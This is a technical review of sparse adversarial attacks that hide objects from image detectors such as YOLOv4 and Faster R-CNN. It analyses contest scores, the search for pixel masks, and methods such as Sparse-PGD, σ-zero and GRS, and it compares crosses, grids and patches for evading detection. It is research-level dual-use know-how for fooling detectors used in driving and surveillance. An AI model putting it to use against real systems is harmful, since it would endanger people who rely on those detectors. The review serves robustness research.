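RPAttack's 3,149 and Bao's 3,140 are on different scales, so they can't be compared directly. Huang and colleagues report that RPAttack averages 3.149 points per image over two detectors, and the table multiplies this by 1,000. The comparable figure for Bao is 2,784. Wu and colleagues' 2,999 is also on a different scale from Bao's 3,140, which is why it is lower even though their entry finished two places higher.

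Zhao and colleagues' score of 3,071 is probably a total over all four detectors, although they define the final score as a sum over the two known ones. If 3,071 covered only the known detectors, they would have beaten the second-placed entry on those detectors by 72 points and still finished seventh, which is possible only if their attack transferred badly to the hidden detectors. As a four-detector total, 3,071 is just below Bao's 3,140, which fits a seventh-place finish. Huang and colleagues report a score of 2,760 for Object Hider on the two known detectors, though this number is not in Zhao and colleagues' own table. That would leave 311 points for the hidden detectors, close to the 356 that Bao reports. Most likely, the team chose between its own attacks using the two-detector sum, the only score it could compute, and then published its official result.

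Bao's breakdown also shows how much of the contest depended on transfer. His attack earned 1,610 points on YOLOv4, 1,174 on Faster R-CNN and only 356 on the two hidden detectors together, which is 9% of the points available on those two. The winners do not publish such a breakdown, but they report that the images they computed on YOLOv4 alone scored more than 2,500. One detector gives at most 2,000, so at least 500 points came from detectors they had not attacked.

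The ranking reflects how many variants a team tried as well as how good its method was. Zhao and colleagues' better method scored 1,507 by itself. Combining the results of three grid densities raised the score to 2,400, and adding three patch sizes raised it to 3,071. Wu and colleagues also kept the highest-scoring pattern for each image, which raised their YOLOv4 score from 1,515 for their best single pattern to 1,563.

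### Success rate, detection rate and mean average precision

For a vanishing attack, Wu and colleagues define the success rate as the share of images in which the detector reports nothing. The detection rate after attack is the share of target objects that the detector still finds. Suppose an attack hides the only object in one image and eight of the nine objects in another. The success rate is 50%, but the detection rate after attack is 10%, because the detector still finds one of the ten objects. The contest's second factor is the share of objects removed from each image, averaged over the images, which is 94% here.

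On Faster R-CNN, one of Wu and colleagues' patterns had a success rate of only 15.3%, even though it left just 39.5% of the boxes. The share of remaining boxes is close to a detection rate, but Wu and colleagues don't match each box to an object, so a new false box would count as a surviving one.

By contrast, mAP matches each box to an object. A reported box counts as correct only if it has the right class and its IoU with a hand-labelled box exceeds a set threshold. Some contests average the result over ten IoU thresholds, and SafeBench's *Challenge Tracks* use such an average for attacks on detectors in autonomous driving. The usual thresholds run from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. A box shifted sideways by a fifth of its width has an IoU of 0.67 and is wrong at six of these ten thresholds, but the AnalytiCup would have given no points for that shift.

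mAP and the contest score can disagree completely. The targeted DPatch brings mAP close to zero, but if an image contains one object and the detector now reports only the patch, the number of boxes is still one and the contest score is zero. Conversely, an attack that lowers every box's confidence from 0.9 to just under the reporting threshold gets full credit for removing all the boxes. But evaluators often compute mAP with a much lower confidence cut-off, so the same boxes still count as correct detections. Huang and colleagues' statement that hiding all objects brings mAP to zero holds only if the evaluator also discards the hidden boxes.

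### What kind of attacker the limits describe

The entrants and later authors mostly justify the limits by arguing that an attacker in the physical world controls only a small area. Zhao and colleagues apply this argument to autonomous vehicles and surveillance cameras, and Huang and colleagues also use it. Wang and colleagues' survey of physical attacks partly supports it, since an attacker can stick a printed patch on a car but cannot change the sky.

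Physical tests by Yan and colleagues found that attacks with connected patches can work in the real world. The attacker may not need access to the target object. Like DPatch, the patch in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection* (2019) sat in the top left corner and affected the detection of objects elsewhere in the image. Smaller patches succeeded less often, so a tight pixel limit makes such an attack harder.

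Each AnalytiCup entrant computed a separate perturbation for every finished photograph, setting the exact colour of each changed pixel. A printed patch, by contrast, has to keep working as a street camera takes a new picture every fraction of a second, from a new angle and in different light. Wang and colleagues describe the usual remedy, called expectation over transformation, in which the attacker optimises a single perturbation over many random changes to the image. Typical ranges are rotations of up to 15 degrees either way, sizes from 0.25 to 1.25 times the original, and brightness shifts of up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Among the entries, HNM-PGD came closest to this with its flips and crops, but it used them to improve transfer.

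Thin lines fade the most when the camera is farther away. If a car 4 metres long fills 250 pixels, a line one pixel thick corresponds to a strip of tape 1.6 centimetres wide. From four times as far away, the tape covers only a quarter of a pixel's width. The camera blends it with the surrounding paint, so a change from black to white shrinks to about a quarter of its strength. A solid patch gets smaller too, but the pixels inside it keep their colour.

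Wang and colleagues explain that cameras are unlikely to capture extreme differences between neighbouring pixels, so designers of physical attacks often add a penalty for them, the total variation:

TV(δ) = Σ √( (δ_{i,j} − δ_{i+1,j})² + (δ_{i,j} − δ_{i,j+1})² )

where i and j are the row and column of a pixel. For a perturbation that is 1 on a straight line of 100 pixels and 0 elsewhere, the sum is about 201. For a solid square of 10 by 10 pixels it is about 39. The two change the same number of pixels, so the contest budget treats them alike, but the line pays five times the penalty. Physical attackers often add another penalty for colours that a printer cannot reproduce, while the contest allowed any colour at any pixel.

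Bao writes that square and round patches are easy to make physically but use too many pixels for this task, so he chose long thin shapes. Zhang and colleagues say that HNM-PGD could serve in physical attacks but report no physical test. SafeBench's rules are closer to what a real attacker can do, because entrants design the texture of traffic objects and cannot place pixels wherever the gradient is largest.

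Another reason for small budgets, given by Huang and colleagues and Wu and colleagues, is that people notice large perturbations. That argument is weak without a limit on the perturbation's strength. Zhao and colleagues, for example, say the noise in their own adversarial images is obvious.

The limits suit an attacker who sticks things onto a scene, but the freedom to set exact pixel values for each image suits one who edits the image file before it reaches the detector, for example to get a picture past an automatic filter. An attacker who edits files could also change all 250,000 pixels slightly, which would be harder to see, and would have no reason to stop at 5,000. The region limit reduces this mismatch somewhat, since ten connected shapes are easier to cut out and attach than 5,000 separate dots. None of the five entries' papers reports printing the patterns, putting them in a scene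 and photographing them from several distances, which would be necessary to find out whether they work outside the computer.

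## Why choosing the pixels is a hard search problem

An attacker under these limits has to decide which pixels to change and which colours to give them. Zhang and colleagues state this problem for a pixel budget alone. With the region limit added, it becomes

maximise J(x + t ⊙ M) over M and t, subject to Σ M_i ≤ k, R(M) ≤ r and 0 ≤ x + t ≤ 1

J is the objective the attacker wants to increase, such as the negative of the highest confidence in the image. R(M) counts the 8-connected regions of the mask. In the AnalytiCup, k was 5,000 and r was 10. Choosing M is harder than choosing t, because the masked gradient steps described earlier can find a good t once M is fixed.

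### Why the mask has no useful gradient

Each entry of M is either 0 or 1, so the attacker can't change it slightly to see how J changes. The attacker can still compute a derivative by treating M_i as continuous. This derivative equals g_i · t_i, where g_i is the gradient of J with respect to the three colour values of pixel i, so it depends on the texture t. For example, suppose a grey pixel at (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) has a gradient of (0.2, −0.5, 0.1). If t turns the pixel white, the derivative is 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.5 + 0.1) = −0.10, and changing the pixel appears to hurt the attack. If t raises red and blue to 1 and lowers green to 0, the derivative is +0.40, and changing the same pixel appears to help.

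The best texture t also depends on the mask M. The gradient of J with respect to t is zero outside the mask, so pixels there never get a better colour and may still look useless later in the search. The best colour for one pixel also depends on which other pixels have changed, because the network combines them. Zhang and colleagues therefore propose alternating between improving M and improving t.

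Even with the best colour, the derivative predicts the effect of a small change, but a sparse attack may turn a pixel from black to white. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) shows that the true change in the objective from altering pixel i differs from the gradient's prediction by at most λ_i C/2, where C is the number of colour channels and λ_i measures how fast the gradient changes with that pixel's colour. With three channels, a predicted gain of 0.40 guarantees an improvement only if λ_i is below about 0.27.

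The paper also measured the correlation between the predicted and true effect of adding a pixel, partway through an attack on image classifiers. It was 0.10 to 0.28 on nine classifiers for CIFAR-10 (photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes), all trained to resist attacks. On five classifiers for ImageNet, with photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, it was −0.21 to 0.04. The predictions may well be less accurate for detectors, since Zhang and colleagues point out that many detectors contain steps that have no gradient.

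The L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, is easier to constrain than the L0 count, but it doesn't limit how many values change. An L1 norm of 10 can come from ten values changed by 1 or a thousand changed by 0.01.

### How many masks there are

There are about 10^10,642 ways to choose 5,000 pixels out of 250,000. The region limit removes almost all of them, and a counting argument gives an upper bound on how many remain.

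We can bound the number of masks that satisfy both limits by tracing each mask from one starting pixel in each of its ten regions. The trace visits the mask's pixels one by one, beginning with these ten, and checks whether each neighbour not yet considered belongs to the mask. Neighbours that do are visited later. A starting pixel has at most eight neighbours to check, a pixel reached by a diagonal step has at most five, and a pixel reached by a sideways or vertical step has at most three. That makes at most 5 × 4,990 + 10 × 8 = 25,030 checks, and 4,990 of the answers are "yes". The starting pixels and the answers together determine the mask. There are about 10^47 ways to choose the starting pixels and about 10^5,428 ways to arrange the answers, so at most about 10^5,475 masks satisfy both limits. This is fewer than one in 10^5,100 of the original masks.

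That still leaves far too many masks to try. For example, six lines across the full width of the image, three rows apart and joined by short bridges, form one region of 3,010 pixels. The attacker can choose the other 1,990 pixels from the 5,990 unused ones that touch a line, and every choice leaves the mask connected. This layout alone allows more than 10^1,600 masks.

### Why fewer masks don't make the search easier

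Suppose each pixel had a fixed score and the attacker wanted the highest total. If the only constraint were a budget of k pixels, the attacker could sort the pixels by score and keep the top k, however many possible masks there were.

Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, show that projection onto a pixel budget works in the same way. A gradient step has produced an image y that differs from the original x everywhere, and the task is to find the closest valid image that differs from x in at most k pixels. For each pixel, clip y to the valid range, call the result z, and compute

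φ_i = Σ_c (y_ic − x_ic)² − Σ_c (y_ic − z_ic)²

where c runs over the colour channels. Then keep z at the k pixels with the largest φ and restore the others. In a greyscale image, a pixel that the step moved from 0.5 to 0.9 has φ = 0.16. One moved from 0.9 to 1.4 has to be clipped to 1, so its φ is only 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09, and it ranks lower despite the larger step. The result is exact as a projection, but the closest allowed image need not be the strongest attack.

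Sorting pixels stops working once the region limit applies, because a pixel's usefulness then depends on how many extra pixels must change to connect it. Suppose an attack needs three key pixels, at (100, 100), (100, 160) and (300, 300). If the rules allow three regions, three changed pixels are enough. If they allow only two, the attacker can join the first two key pixels with a path of 61 pixels, including both endpoints, and change the third separately, for a total of 62.

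With one region, the total number of pixels depends on the path that joins the first pair. Under 8-connectivity, a straight line between them and a V that runs diagonally to (130, 130) and back both have 61 pixels, so an attacker who solved the two-region problem first would have no reason to prefer the V. But the third pixel is 200 steps from the straight line, for a total of 261 pixels. It is only 170 steps from the tip of the V, for a total of 231, which is the minimum.

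The attacker wanted only three of the 231 pixels, but the other 228 can carry adversarial colours too, so the best route may be a longer one through more useful pixels. Choosing a connected set with the highest total score under a budget is a budgeted connected-subgraph problem. It includes the Steiner tree problem, which is to find the smallest network that links given points. The Steiner tree problem is NP-hard on a grid, meaning no known method solves every case in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the grid. Allowing diagonal contacts doesn't remove the difficulty, because turning the grid by 45 degrees makes sideways steps diagonal and keeps the distances.

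Finding the best attack under a pixel budget alone is also NP-hard, according to Zhang and colleagues, because real pixels don't have fixed scores that add up. But with only a budget, the attacker can turn an illegal mask into a legal one at each step with a single sort. If there is also a region limit, the attacker must solve a hard problem at every step. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, though, and an attacker who needs only a good mask can use shortcuts.

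### Elimination and top-k projection

Most methods for choosing scattered pixels come from work on classifiers. The L0 attack by Carlini and Wagner starts with a mask that is too large and shrinks it:

1. Find a perturbation that fools the classifier while keeping the L2 norm small, with every pixel available.
2. Estimate each pixel's contribution by multiplying its change by the gradient there.
3. Restore the pixels that contribute least and bar them from further changes.
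4. Repeat with the remaining pixels until the attack fails, then return the last success.

The method is slow because each round runs a complete attack, and it can't restore a pixel it removed too early. In Croce and Hein's tests on CIFAR-10, it fooled the classifier on every image with a median of 11 changed pixels. Their black-box attack, CornerSearch, needed a median of two pixels but failed on 0.4% of the images.

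CornerSearch tries every pixel separately in the eight colours whose three channels are each 0 or 1. It ranks these one-pixel changes by how far each moves the classifier towards a wrong answer, then draws random combinations from the top of the list. If the list holds 100 changes, the first is 199 times as likely to be drawn as the last. An ImageNet photograph has 50,176 pixels, so this ranking alone takes about 400,000 runs of the classifier. For an AnalytiCup image, it would take two million runs of the detector.

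PGD₀, from the same paper, needs much less computation. It takes a gradient step on all pixels, applies the exact projection above, and repeats. When limited to changing 100 pixels per image on a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, it fooled the classifier on 39.3% of the images, while CornerSearch fooled it on 64.0%.

Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, say that PGD₀ is very likely to get stuck in a local optimum. One reason may be that the projection tends to keep the first pixels chosen unless the steps are large. A greyscale pixel that has already changed by 0.8 has φ = 0.64, whereas a new pixel that has changed by 0.1 in one step has φ = 0.01. The projection restores the new pixel to its original colour, so it has to start again at the next step.

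### Smoothing the count

Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replace the count with a function that has a gradient:

Σ_i δ_i² / (δ_i² + σ), with σ = 0.001

A change of 0.5 counts as 0.996 of a changed input value, a change of 0.1 as 0.91 and a change of 0.01 as 0.09. The attack divides the total count by the number of input values, adds a loss that is zero only when the classifier is wrong, and lowers the resulting sum. It therefore switches between making the image adversarial and making the perturbation sparser, and the attacker doesn't have to tune a weight between the two goals.

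When Cinà and colleagues removed parts of the method, they found that the smooth count alone leaves small changes at every input value. They therefore set every change below a threshold to zero after each step. The threshold starts at 0.3, rises a little whenever the classifier is wrong and falls whenever it is right. Most of the selection happens in this thresholding, which is a simpler rule than keeping the k largest changes because the number kept can vary.

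The method counts colour values separately, so a pixel changed in all three channels counts three times. On a CIFAR-10 classifier trained to resist attacks, it changed a median of 11 values, compared with 16 for the closest competitor, which must start from an image the classifier already gets wrong. On four ImageNet classifiers, the medians ranged from 3 to 23 of the 150,528 values in each image.

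### A continuous stand-in for the mask

Sparse-PGD, Zhong and Liu's attack, keeps the mask and the texture separate but gives each pixel a continuous score m̃_i. A sigmoid squeezes the scores into the range from 0 to 1, and the k highest become ones in the mask. To update the scores, the attack computes the gradient as if the last step, the choice of the top k, did not exist:

gradient for m̃ = (gradient for δ) ⊙ t ⊙ σ′(m̃)

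Here σ′ is the slope of the sigmoid. Because the formula includes the texture, a pixel with a poor colour still gets a poor score. One version of the attack addresses this by also updating the colours of pixels outside the mask, weighting their gradients by the squeezed score. Another updates only the pixels inside the mask. With a budget of 20 of 1,024 pixels, on a CIFAR-10 classifier trained against faint changes with an L-infinity limit, the first version left 15.6% of all test images correctly classified and the second left 9.0%. On one trained with an L2 limit, the first left 5.8% and the second 6.3%.

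Small updates to the scores usually don't change the mask. If the last pixel in the mask has a score of 0.62 and the next one 0.55, raising the second to 0.60 leaves the mask unchanged. When the mask hasn't changed for three iterations and the attack still fails, Zhong and Liu give all the scores new random values.

### Random search, with and without the gradient

Sparse-RS (sparse random search) uses no gradient. It starts with k random pixels in random extreme colours, swaps some of them for other random pixels, and keeps the new set only if the loss falls. It swaps fewer pixels at a time as the search proceeds.

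Most of the search's efficiency comes from keeping only the changes that improve the attack. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* illustrates this with an image of 1,024 pixels, of which 50 are helpful. The attacker may change 20 pixels and needs ten of them to be helpful. An attack that picks a new set at every step, without knowing which pixels help, succeeds at most about once in 70 million steps. One that swaps a single random pixel at a time and keeps only improvements needs about 300 steps on average. The example assumes that each helpful pixel contributes the same amount, independently of the others. In the paper's measurements, the combined effect of adding one pixel and removing another was indeed close to the sum of their separate effects.

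The paper's own attack, Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), keeps this rule and uses the gradient only to suggest swaps:

1. Score each unused pixel by the improvement the gradient predicts for its best extreme colour, and each used pixel by its predicted contribution.
2. Draw pixels to add at random, with a mild preference for high scores.
3. Draw pixels to remove, with a stronger preference for low contributions.
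4. Give each new pixel the extreme colour indicated by the signs of its gradient.
5. Run the classifier and keep the swap only if the true loss falls. Until a swap succeeds, don't propose the same pixels again.

The two preferences differ because the gradient ranks pixels already in use more reliably than unused ones. On four ImageNet classifiers trained to resist attacks, the rank correlation between the gradient's scores and the true effect was 0.63 to 0.65 for removing pixels. For adding pixels, it was only 0.06 to 0.12 across all five ImageNet classifiers. On two of the four classifiers, adding a pixel from the highest-scoring 0.1% of unused pixels made the attack slightly worse on average, although the gradient predicted an improvement.

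The paper compares GRS with earlier attacks. The table below shows the percentage of test images that the classifier still labelled correctly, so a lower number means a stronger attack. For Sparse-PGD, it shows the better of the two versions.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, standard, 5 pixels | CIFAR-10, trained against faint changes, 20 pixels | CIFAR-10, trained against Sparse-PGD, 20 pixels | ImageNet, standard, 50 pixels | ImageNet, robust transformer, 50 pixels |
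|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GreedyPixel | 61.1 | 49.3 | 83.3 | 42.2 | 58.6 |
| PGD₀ | 23.5 | 23.7 | 85.1 | 48.2 | 55.1 |
| σ-zero | 26.7 | 23.3 | 85.8 | 5.7 | 37.2 |
| Sparse-PGD | 8.7 | 9.4 | 80.5 | 3.7 | 30.5 |
| Sparse-RS | 6.8 | 7.2 | 61.4 | 5.3 | 40.3 |
| GRS | 6.0 | 4.6 | 58.0 | 3.3 | 26.4 |

GreedyPixel ranks the pixels only once, by their gradients in the unaltered image, and performs poorly. Any detector attack that chooses its whole mask from the first gradient may have the same problem.

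The third column shows how much relying on gradients can weaken an attack. Training against Sparse-PGD gave the classifier misleading gradients, so Sparse-PGD failed on about 20% more of the test images than random search did. GRS also uses gradients, and letting it accept every proposed swap weakened it, leaving 9 to 29 percentage points more images correctly classified. On one CIFAR-10 classifier trained with an L2 limit, GRS was weaker than a combination of Sparse-RS and both versions of Sparse-PGD, leaving 6.4% of images correctly classified rather than 4.7%.

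The table's results for σ-zero seem to contradict those of Cinà and colleagues, who found that it beat both Sparse-PGD and Sparse-RS in 17 of 18 comparisons. They counted changed colour values and ran most attacks for 1,000 iterations, whereas the table counts changed pixels and allows 10,000. An attack designed to change few values gains nothing from altering all three channels of a pixel, although a pixel budget counts that as one change. The longer runs also help Sparse-RS, which improves slowly. These differences probably explain much of the gap, but neither paper measures their effects separately.

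None of these methods can handle the region limit without changes. If a line is 100 pixels long and one pixel thick, removing any of its 98 inner pixels splits it into two regions, and adding a pixel that touches no existing region creates another. Once a mask has used all ten regions, a search by single swaps is mostly limited to adding and removing pixels at the edges of regions. To move a line ten pixels to the left, the search would have to go through many intermediate masks, some of which would probably raise the loss and be rejected.

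### Penalties and budgets for groups of pixels

Group-sparse attacks fall between attacks that change scattered pixels and attacks that change connected regions. They divide the image into small blocks and try to change few of them. *Structured Adversarial Attack* (2018) forms the blocks by sliding a square window across the image, and neighbouring blocks overlap if the window moves by less than its width. The attack adds a penalty based on the group lasso, which sums the L2 norms of the changes in each block and so tends to leave whole blocks unchanged. *Sparse and Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via a Homotopy Algorithm* (2021) penalises the number of changed blocks directly and limits how much each value can change.

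In *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues, 2025), the penalty is a smooth count of overlapping groups:

Σ_b ( 1 − exp( −Σ_{i in b} δ_i² / 2σ² ) )

When σ is small, a group b counts as almost 1 if anything in it has changed and as 0 otherwise. In a row of pixels with groups of four that start at every second pixel, each pixel away from the ends belongs to two groups. Four changed pixels far apart therefore touch eight groups, while four adjacent ones touch only three or four, depending on where they start. The penalty thus favors adjacent changes without fixing their position in advance. Heshmati and colleagues report a 100% success rate on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and say that earlier group-sparse attacks either succeeded less often or did not always produce structured changes.

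However, changing pixels in only a few groups doesn't guarantee few connected regions. A 10 by 10 block with changes only in two opposite corners is one group but contains two regions. A line across a 500-pixel-wide image is a single region but passes through 50 such blocks, so a group penalty favours compact patches over long lines.

Zhong and Liu's group version of Sparse-PGD comes closer to a true region limit. The attacker chooses a shape, such as a 10 by 10 square or a complete row, and the attack scores each possible position of that shape instead of each pixel. The highest-scoring positions become the mask. Ten copies of a connected shape form at most ten regions. On an AnalytiCup image, ten squares of 22 by 22 pixels would use 4,840 pixels, which satisfies both limits. The selection step is again a simple sort, because the attacker has ruled out all other shapes. There are about 10^47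 ways to place the ten squares, compared with the upper bound of 10^5,475 for free shapes.

The cost of that restriction was small on ordinary classifiers. With a budget of 200 scattered pixels, the version of Sparse-PGD that updates colours only inside the mask left 0.2% of test images from a 100-class subset of ImageNet correctly classified. Two 10 by 10 squares left 4.6%, and one full row of 224 pixels left 5.2%. (The paper also gives 1.7% for a single 14 by 14 square, but with 500 test images every percentage should be a multiple of 0.2, and the same figure appears in its CIFAR-10 results.)

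Changing connected pixels fooled a CIFAR-10 classifier trained to resist scattered changes more often than changing scattered ones did. Under the strongest combination of attacks, the classifier was still correct on 61.7% of images with 20 scattered pixels changed, but on only 26.7% with one 5 by 5 square changed. The square's five extra pixels are unlikely to explain so large a difference. More likely, the training had prepared the classifier for scattered changes but not for patches. Limiting the number of connected regions makes the search harder, but the masks it allows aren't always weaker.

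## Crosses, stars and grids placed on each object

The simplest way to avoid the search is to fix the mask in advance. The attacker runs the detector on the original photograph and draws the same thin connected shape on every predicted box. Masked gradient steps then optimize only the texture. Each shape forms one region, so the shapes on up to ten objects stay within the AnalytiCup's region limit wherever the objects are. The attacker can also count the mask's pixels before the attack starts. DPAttack by Wu and colleagues and the Sparse Adversarial Attack by Bao, two of the best contest entries, worked this way.

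### Bao's crosses

Bao draws a cross on each object, with the arms meeting at the centre of the box. He chooses the centre because he expects the features near it to matter most, since YOLOv4's training assigns each object the anchor that best resembles its true box. His other reason is that NMS tends to delete boxes far from the centre.

The second reason is weak, because neighbouring boxes can take the central box's place once the attack has suppressed it. The arms of the cross may help, since they also run through the neighbouring boxes, but this benefit would come from the length of the arms, wherever they meet.

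Huang and colleagues tested placement on photographs of sheep from Pascal VOC 2007, using the full 2% budget each time. With at most ten regions, changes at the centres of the boxes hid 98.7% of the objects from YOLOv4 and 81.6% from Faster R-CNN, while changes at random positions hid 87.4% and 60.4%. Without the region limit, changes at random positions hid more of the objects from Faster R-CNN than changes at the centres did, 87.7% compared with 72.9%. A few patches at random positions can miss the sheep, so the result with the region limit may only show that a patch should lie on the object.

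Bao chose a cross because squares and circles concentrate the change in one part of the image, which he thinks limits an attack that can change only a few pixels. He varies the thickness of the arms with the number of detected objects. He doesn't give the widths, but they have to vary to stay within the pixel limit. If the arms are 200 pixels long, 5,000 pixels are enough for one cross 12 pixels thick. Ten crosses fit only if they are one pixel thick, which takes 3,990 pixels. At two pixels thick, they would take 7,960. Bao believes thinner crosses are stronger because they affect a wider range of image features. He reports that his experiments confirm this, but gives no figures.

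According to Bao, the shrinking texture steps described earlier also help avoid local optima. Suppose the best value for a colour is 137 and the attack starts at 100. Steps of 16 take it to 132, then move it back and forth between 148 and 132. Steps of 4 and then 1 can bring it to 137.

The attack on both detectors together scored 1,610 out of 2,000 on YOLOv4 and 1,174 on Faster R-CNN. Bao doesn't say how many pixels it changed or how many boxes it removed, but the scoring formula sets limits on both. To average 1.61 points per image on YOLOv4, the attack must have removed an average of at least 80% of the detector's boxes per image, with crosses that changed an average of at most 1,950 pixels, or 0.78% of the image. The contest ran both detectors on the same altered images, so if the number of changed pixels was similar from image to image, Faster R-CNN lost between 59% and 73% of its boxes.

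### Stars and grids in DPAttack

Wu and colleagues use two kinds of shape, a star that they call "asteroid-shaped" and a grid of crossing lines. Their attack runs as follows:

1. Run the detector on the original image and collect its boxes.
2. Draw the chosen shape in every box, and set the mask to one on its lines.
3. Run the detector on the altered image and add up the hinge loss over the boxes that still score above the threshold.
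4. Change the colours on the lines by one gradient step, clip them to the valid range and leave all other pixels as they were.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no box is left or the iterations run out.

A box that first appears during the attack enters the loss in step 3, but it gets no lines of its own because the mask comes from the first run. The attack can suppress it only by changing pixels already assigned to other objects.

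A denser shape hides more boxes but changes more pixels. The last column below shows the score that each of three patterns would get on YOLOv4 under the contest formula if it removed every box while changing the stated share of pixels.

| Pattern on YOLOv4 | Images with no box left | Pixels changed | Reported score | Score if every box vanished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denser pattern | 100% | 1.54% | 1,158 | 1,230 |
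| 2 by 2 grid | 100% | 0.87% | 1,457 | 1,565 |
| Sparser pattern | 75% | 0.45% | 1,423 | 1,775 |

The last two columns should agree in the first two rows, because a success rate of 100% means that no box remains. The reported scores are 6% to 7% lower, probably because the success rates come from the small sample mentioned earlier (probably 52 images) and the scores come from a different set (perhaps all 1,000 images), where some boxes remained.

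The results for Faster R-CNN also fit a sample of 52 images. The 2 by 2 grid removed every box in 61.5% of the images (32 of 52), and another single pattern did so in 65.4% (34 of 52). The smallest number of images that can produce both of these rates and the 75% in the table is 52. One image out of 52 changes a success rate by almost two percentage points, so small differences between patterns mean little.

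Wu and colleagues' ensemble, which keeps the best-scoring pattern for each image, scored 1,563 on YOLOv4 and 1,436 on Faster R-CNN. On YOLOv4 it scored higher than every single pattern but had a lower success rate than the 2 by 2 grid. This can happen because the score depends on how few pixels change as well as how many boxes disappear. For example, if an image has ten boxes and the grid removes them all by changing 0.87% of the pixels, it scores 1.565. If the sparser pattern removes nine by changing 0.45%, it scores 1.775 × 0.9 = 1.598. The ensemble keeps the sparser pattern because it scores 0.033 more, even though the attack then fails because one box remains.

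With these pixel shares, the sparser pattern scores higher when it removes more than 88% of the boxes, so it can leave one box and still score higher only in images with at least nine boxes. The different samples may explain the rest of the gap, because the ensemble's success rate is inconsistent with a sample of 52.

Bao's crosses scored 47 points higher than Wu and colleagues' ensemble on YOLOv4 but 262 points lower on Faster R-CNN. Grids may work better than crosses against Faster R-CNN, but the two attacks also used different losses, and Wu and colleagues could choose from several patterns for each image.

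### Do lines beat blocks?

After the contest, Zhang and colleagues, who had entered HNM-PGD, reviewed the other top solutions. They concluded that thin lines affected the detectors more than blocks did and needed fewer pixels, while location mattered less. They conjectured that a block influences only a small part of a convolution's output while a line crosses a wider area, and hoped to check this with methods for verifying neural networks.

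A count of feature-map cells shows how the explanation would work. A block of 30 by 30 pixels has 900 pixels, and a cross with two arms of 3 by 151 pixels has 897. On a map with a stride of 32, the block touches at most four cells. Each arm of the cross spans five or six, so the cross usually touches nine to eleven. The following averages cover every possible position of the two shapes relative to the cells, including those where an arm straddles a boundary:

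| Stride | Cells touched by the block | Cells touched by the cross | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 3.6 | 11.0 | 3.0 |
| 16 | 7.9 | 22.1 | 2.8 |
| 8 | 21.4 | 47.8 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 68.1 | 113.3 | 1.7 |

The advantage of the cross shrinks on finer maps. YOLOv4 predicts from maps with strides of 8, 16 and 32, and the strides of the contest's Faster R-CNN start at 4, so counting cells only at stride 32 overstates the advantage of lines. When a contest image is enlarged from 500 to 608 pixels for YOLOv4, the block usually still touches four cells but can touch up to nine, and the cross usually touches eleven to thirteen.

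Spreading the same number of changed pixels over more cells also leaves fewer in each. At a stride of 32, the block changes about 250 pixels in each cell it touches, and the cross changes about 80. If the damage to a cell were proportional to the number of changed pixels, the two shapes would do equal damage overall. The cross does more damage only if the first 80 changed pixels in a cell do more harm than the next 80.

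A bigger omission is the receptive field, which in YOLOv4's backbone is wider than the whole input image, so the block can influence distant cells as well. The important factor is how quickly that influence fades, which Oonishi and Nakai (2025) studied directly in *Universal Shape of Strong Remote Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*. They show that in networks built mainly from filters 3 pixels wide with a stride of one, the effect of each changed pixel spreads out in rough circles.

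A study of patches placed away from the target found that the strongest shape depends on the network. In a test that imitated autonomous driving, it was a crescent. An earlier Japanese study, *Optimal Remote Adversarial Patches are NOT Rectangles* (Oonishi and Nakai, 2022), found that replacing rectangles with arcs lowered the mean detection rate from 12.81% to 9.27%.

An arc makes sense if a changed pixel's influence fades with distance equally in every direction, because an arc keeps the changed pixels close to the target without covering it. If the patch may cover the target, the same reasoning favours a solid disc, which packs a given number of pixels as close as possible to a single point. So this fading alone can't explain why crosses work. They would need a further advantage, such as reaching many candidate boxes centred at different points.

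The 2023 work on contours by Zhang and colleagues (a different group from HNM-PGD's) has the best comparison of shapes on detectors. They gave several patterns the same number of pixels, at most 5% of the object's area, and used gradients to optimise the texture of each. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 people in COCO photographs that each detector still found, so lower numbers mean stronger attacks.

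| Pattern | SSD | YOLOv3 | YOLOX | Faster R-CNN | DETR | Deformable DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 95.6 | 92.1 | 99.4 | 98.3 | 99.6 | 97.3 |
| One square | 6.2 | 11.5 | 25.2 | 85.0 | 94.5 | 67.1 |
| Four squares | 22.8 | 17.0 | 43.3 | 76.4 | 90.4 | 46.2 |
| Small grid | 2.0 | 0.4 | 5.6 | 46.9 | 85.7 | 20.0 |
| 2 by 2 grid | 0.9 | 0.2 | 5.3 | 28.3 | 75.3 | 7.8 |
| Strip | 1.1 | 0.8 | 3.6 | 16.8 | 47.9 | 4.4 |

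The 2 by 2 grid beat the single square in all 36 comparisons, which covered the detectors here, three other detectors, other kinds of object in COCO, and two driving datasets. For white-box attacks on images, the claim that lines work better than blocks is well supported.

The strip tests the effect of shape less cleanly, because Zhang and colleagues adapted it to each object using a segmentation of the person's body. For other COCO objects, where they had only a coarser segmentation, Faster R-CNN still detected 25.7% of the objects with the strip and 12.1% with the grid.

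The explanation is less certain than the claim. Splitting a block of 900 pixels into four well-separated squares raises the average number of touched cells from 3.6 to about 8 at a stride of 32, so by this explanation the attack should get stronger. But SSD, YOLOv3 and YOLOX still detected more people with four squares than with one. The results for DETR don't fit the explanation either. DETR uses a single map with a stride of 32, where lines have the largest advantage in cells touched, but switching from the square to the grid hid only another 19% of the people. The same switch hid another 57% on Faster R-CNN, which normally also uses much finer maps.

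Touching more cells may therefore help, but some other property of long lines must matter too. Long lines pass near more candidate centres and reach closer to the object's edges, and these experiments don't separate the two effects.

Others have since used similar shapes. Dong, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *An Asterisk-shaped Patch Attack for Object Detection*, report good results against detectors while changing few pixels. Ran, Wang and colleagues, in *Cross-shaped Adversarial Patch Attack*, attack classifiers with a cross whose lines are one pixel wide and, for ImageNet, 200 pixels long.

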